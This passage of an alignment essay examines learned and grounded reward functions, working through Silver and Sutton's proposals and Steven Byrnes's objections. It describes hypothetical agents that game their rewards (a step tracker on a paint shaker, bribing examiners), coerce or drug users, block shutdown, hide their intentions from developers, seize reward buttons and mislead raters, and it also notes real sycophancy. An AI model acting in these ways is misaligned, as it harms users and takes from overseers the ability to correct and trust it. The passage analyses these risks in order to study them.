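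The objection that preference data is human knowledge, however, needs to distinguish knowledge of how to reach a goal from knowledge of what the goal is. AlphaZero did without human knowledge of how to win at chess, but people still had to specify in the rules that checkmate wins. When Patel asked what a general agent's reward function would be, Sutton answered, "The reward function is arbitrary." For a chess program it is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts. The bitter lesson is about how to pursue a reward, not where the reward should come from. More computation can't remove the need to learn from people what they want.

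Comparisons mix both kinds of knowledge. A rater who chooses a medical answer because it is kind tells the developer something about what people want. Another rater may choose it because it recommends a treatment the rater believes in, which is an opinion about how to do the task. The history of AI gives good reason to expect such opinions to hold a system back.

Silver and Sutton direct their criticism at the second kind, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. They call this human prejudgement and argue that relying on it usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because the agent can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues. Sutton told Patel he was impressed that AlphaZero would sacrifice pieces for a better position and wait a long time for the benefit. A reward model trained on experts' ratings of single moves might have penalized some of those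 sacrifices.

Calling the ceiling "impenetrable" is too strong for tasks where people can recognize a good result they could not have produced. For example, raters taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without needing to know how to control its joints. In such cases, what raters can recognize limits performance, and that limit may be far beyond what they can do themselves. The criticism is much stronger when quality becomes clear only later, as with health advice or a business plan.

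When Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still hold once AI systems could do research themselves, Sutton called it an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70. Extending the lesson by analogy from chess and speech to human values can hardly be more secure than extending it to the next 70 years.

### Rewards measured from consequences

Silver and Sutton propose to replace prejudgement with grounded rewards, which measure an action's consequences. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. A language tutor could use exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, while an expert who reads the recipe can only predict the taste.

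No single measurement would suit an assistant that has to serve many different goals. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a neural network that observes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction then tunes the network. They describe this as optimization at two levels:

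- At the lower level, the agent learns whatever behaviour raises the network's reward.
- At the upper level, training adjusts the network so that the resulting behaviour earns better feedback from the user.

The hope is that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of autonomous learning. This is plausible for some goals. Deciding how much sleep should count towards a reward takes far fewer judgements than ranking every possible piece of health advice, and the reward can then be calculated from measurements. Advice that most experts would reject can also earn a reward if the user's health improves.

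But the network is itself a learned objective, trained on human judgements. The table shows what could go wrong in a simple version that takes a weighted average of two measurements.

| Plan | Steps recorded per day (thousands) | Hours of sleep | Reward with equal weights | Reward with 10% weight on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular walks | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exhausting exercise | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
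| Step tracker attached to a paint shaker | 100 | 8 | 54 | 17.2 |

With equal weights, exhausting exercise scores higher than regular walks. When the tired user complains, the network reduces the weight on steps, and walking then scores higher. Feedback can therefore correct an unbalanced combination, but changing the weights can't correct the third plan, because the paint shaker scores higher than walking as long as steps have any weight.

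Being able to measure a consequence also doesn't guarantee that it is the right one to measure. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit, sales and likes. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings recorded how users reacted to ChatGPT, and the company believed training on them had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

Silver and Sutton use history to argue for grounding. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by invoking spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it. This argument works for physics but only partly for values. Comparisons collected in a slave-owning society might have taught a reward model to approve of slavery. Measurements could have refuted some false beliefs people used to defend slavery, but measuring profits or harvests would not have shown that slavery was wrong.

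### Byrnes's objection and the answers to it

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement-learning agents, agrees that future AI will learn mainly from experience, but he argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the rewards Silver and Sutton propose would make such agents dangerous. The paint shaker is one of his milder examples. A capable agent could also force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off, or drug the user to make them sleep more. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could steal money to hire tutors or bribe the examiner.

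He thinks adding feedback doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can force or manipulate people into giving good feedback. He thinks the second level of optimization doesn't solve it either. He calls a system that chooses weights for 100 different signals "a 100-dimensional snake pit", and such a system can't choose well if every option is bad, however clever it is.

Developers already deal with misbehaving agents by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working, and to make a lot of money, until an agent plans well enough to treat developers' corrections as one more obstacle. It might then hide its intentions until nobody can easily stop it.

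Byrnes quotes a podcast in which Silver addresses a version of this worry, an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible. Silver suggests that a system aiming at human well-being would notice people's distress and change its combination of signals, though he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for reducing signs of distress could change the people or interfere with the signs.

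One of the readers who challenged Byrnes in the comments said that ordinary human feedback would fix his examples, because an agent can't coerce anyone early in training and would get negative feedback for trying. This reader expected subtler failures. An agent might learn a goal that fits the feedback in training but leads to strange behavior in new situations, or it might write safety proposals that convince people but don't work. Byrnes answered that early training doesn't settle what a strong learner will do later, just as a chess program may first learn that losing its queen is bad and still discover good queen sacrifices.

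Another reader suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might say researchers will have time to improve their methods before any AI can do irreparable damage. Byrnes responded that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. He guesses that it does, partly because some very capable people have good values.

A third argument was that exploiting rewards would also hold back the agents' abilities. AlphaZero became so strong in games whose rules it could not exploit, whereas an agent that fools its graders never learns to do the work. Developers would therefore have to solve much of the problem before their agents became dangerous. Byrnes replied with the example of a reward button. Its owner asks an agent to earn $1 billion, waits until the money is in the bank, and checks how the agent got it before pressing the button. This could teach real skills because the owner can see the result,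 but it would stop working once the agent could seize the button. Byrnes also thinks it would fail for alignment research, where people can't reliably tell a correct argument from a convincing one.

Byrnes gives examples to support the claim that every combination of signals is dangerous, but he doesn't prove it. Silver and Sutton's network could also be more flexible than his 100 weights. It takes the agent's interactions with the user as input, so it might learn to recognize a tampered tracker. But the system would then depend on the network's learned judgement of what counts as tampering, which is the kind of dependence that grounded measurements were supposed to reduce. In the reward-button exchange, both sides agree that a reward can teach real skills when people can verify the result afterwards, which supports part of Silver and Sutton's case.

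### What people still write by hand

If learning the objective were simply another case of the bitter lesson, the hand-made parts should shrink as computation grows. Some have shrunk, but many remain.

| What people decide | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions for raters | OpenAI gave the contractors who compared WebGPT's answers a 17-page manual |
| Principles for AI judges | Anthropic's first constitution had 16 |
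| Criteria for particular prompts | Experts curated nearly 3,000 for *Autorubric* |
| Who the raters are | OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT |
| How strongly to restrain the policy | Developers set the KL penalty β |
| When to stop | DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only 400 of 1,700 steps |

Companies also write model specifications, which describe how a model should behave in many kinds of situations. Raters and AI judges can then apply them to individual outputs.

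In the reply's defence, most of this text is short compared with what the reward model learns. Sixteen principles guided judgements on a very large number of conversations. But a short instruction can have a large effect, as the one about evasive answers may have had when crowdworkers evaluated Anthropic's constitutional models.

The parts also differ in whether scale could replace them. Language models already write many rubrics, and better reward models may reduce the need to restrain training or allow it to run longer. The choice of raters is harder to replace. A developer could train a model to predict whose judgement deserves trust, but would first need people to judge who deserves it, and somebody has to choose those people.

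### What would unlimited data and compute produce?

Some alignment researchers judge a safety method by what it would produce with unlimited computation. Chess search passes this test because it would produce perfect play, which is what the programmer wanted. Speech recognition comes close, since it would produce the most accurate transcription that the recording allows.

At best, a learned reward model perfectly predicts what its raters choose under the conditions in which they work. It would then have none of the errors that Gao and colleagues measured, but training a policy against it would still favor the outputs that are chosen most reliably, including any that win raters over by misleading them.

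Suppose that raters choose a misleading answer over an honest one 90 percent of the time when they have three minutes, but only 20 percent of the time when they have a whole day. Suppose also that the two answers start out equally likely, and that each policy is trained at β = 0.1 with unlimited computation and a reward model that perfectly predicts the raters' choices. Training on the three-minute judgements then makes the misleading answer about 3.5 billion times as likely as the honest one, while training on the one-day judgements makes the honest answer about a million times as likely as the misleading one.

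Grounded rewards have a similar problem. The maximum reward is the highest measurement any behaviour can produce, and tampering with the instrument may be the best way to get it.

Giving raters more time, better information and honest help should bring the limit closer to what people would want on reflection. Debate between AI systems and Leike and colleagues' recursive reward modelling are attempts to provide such help. In the example, though, the extra day came from whoever designed the rating task, and more computation would not have added it.
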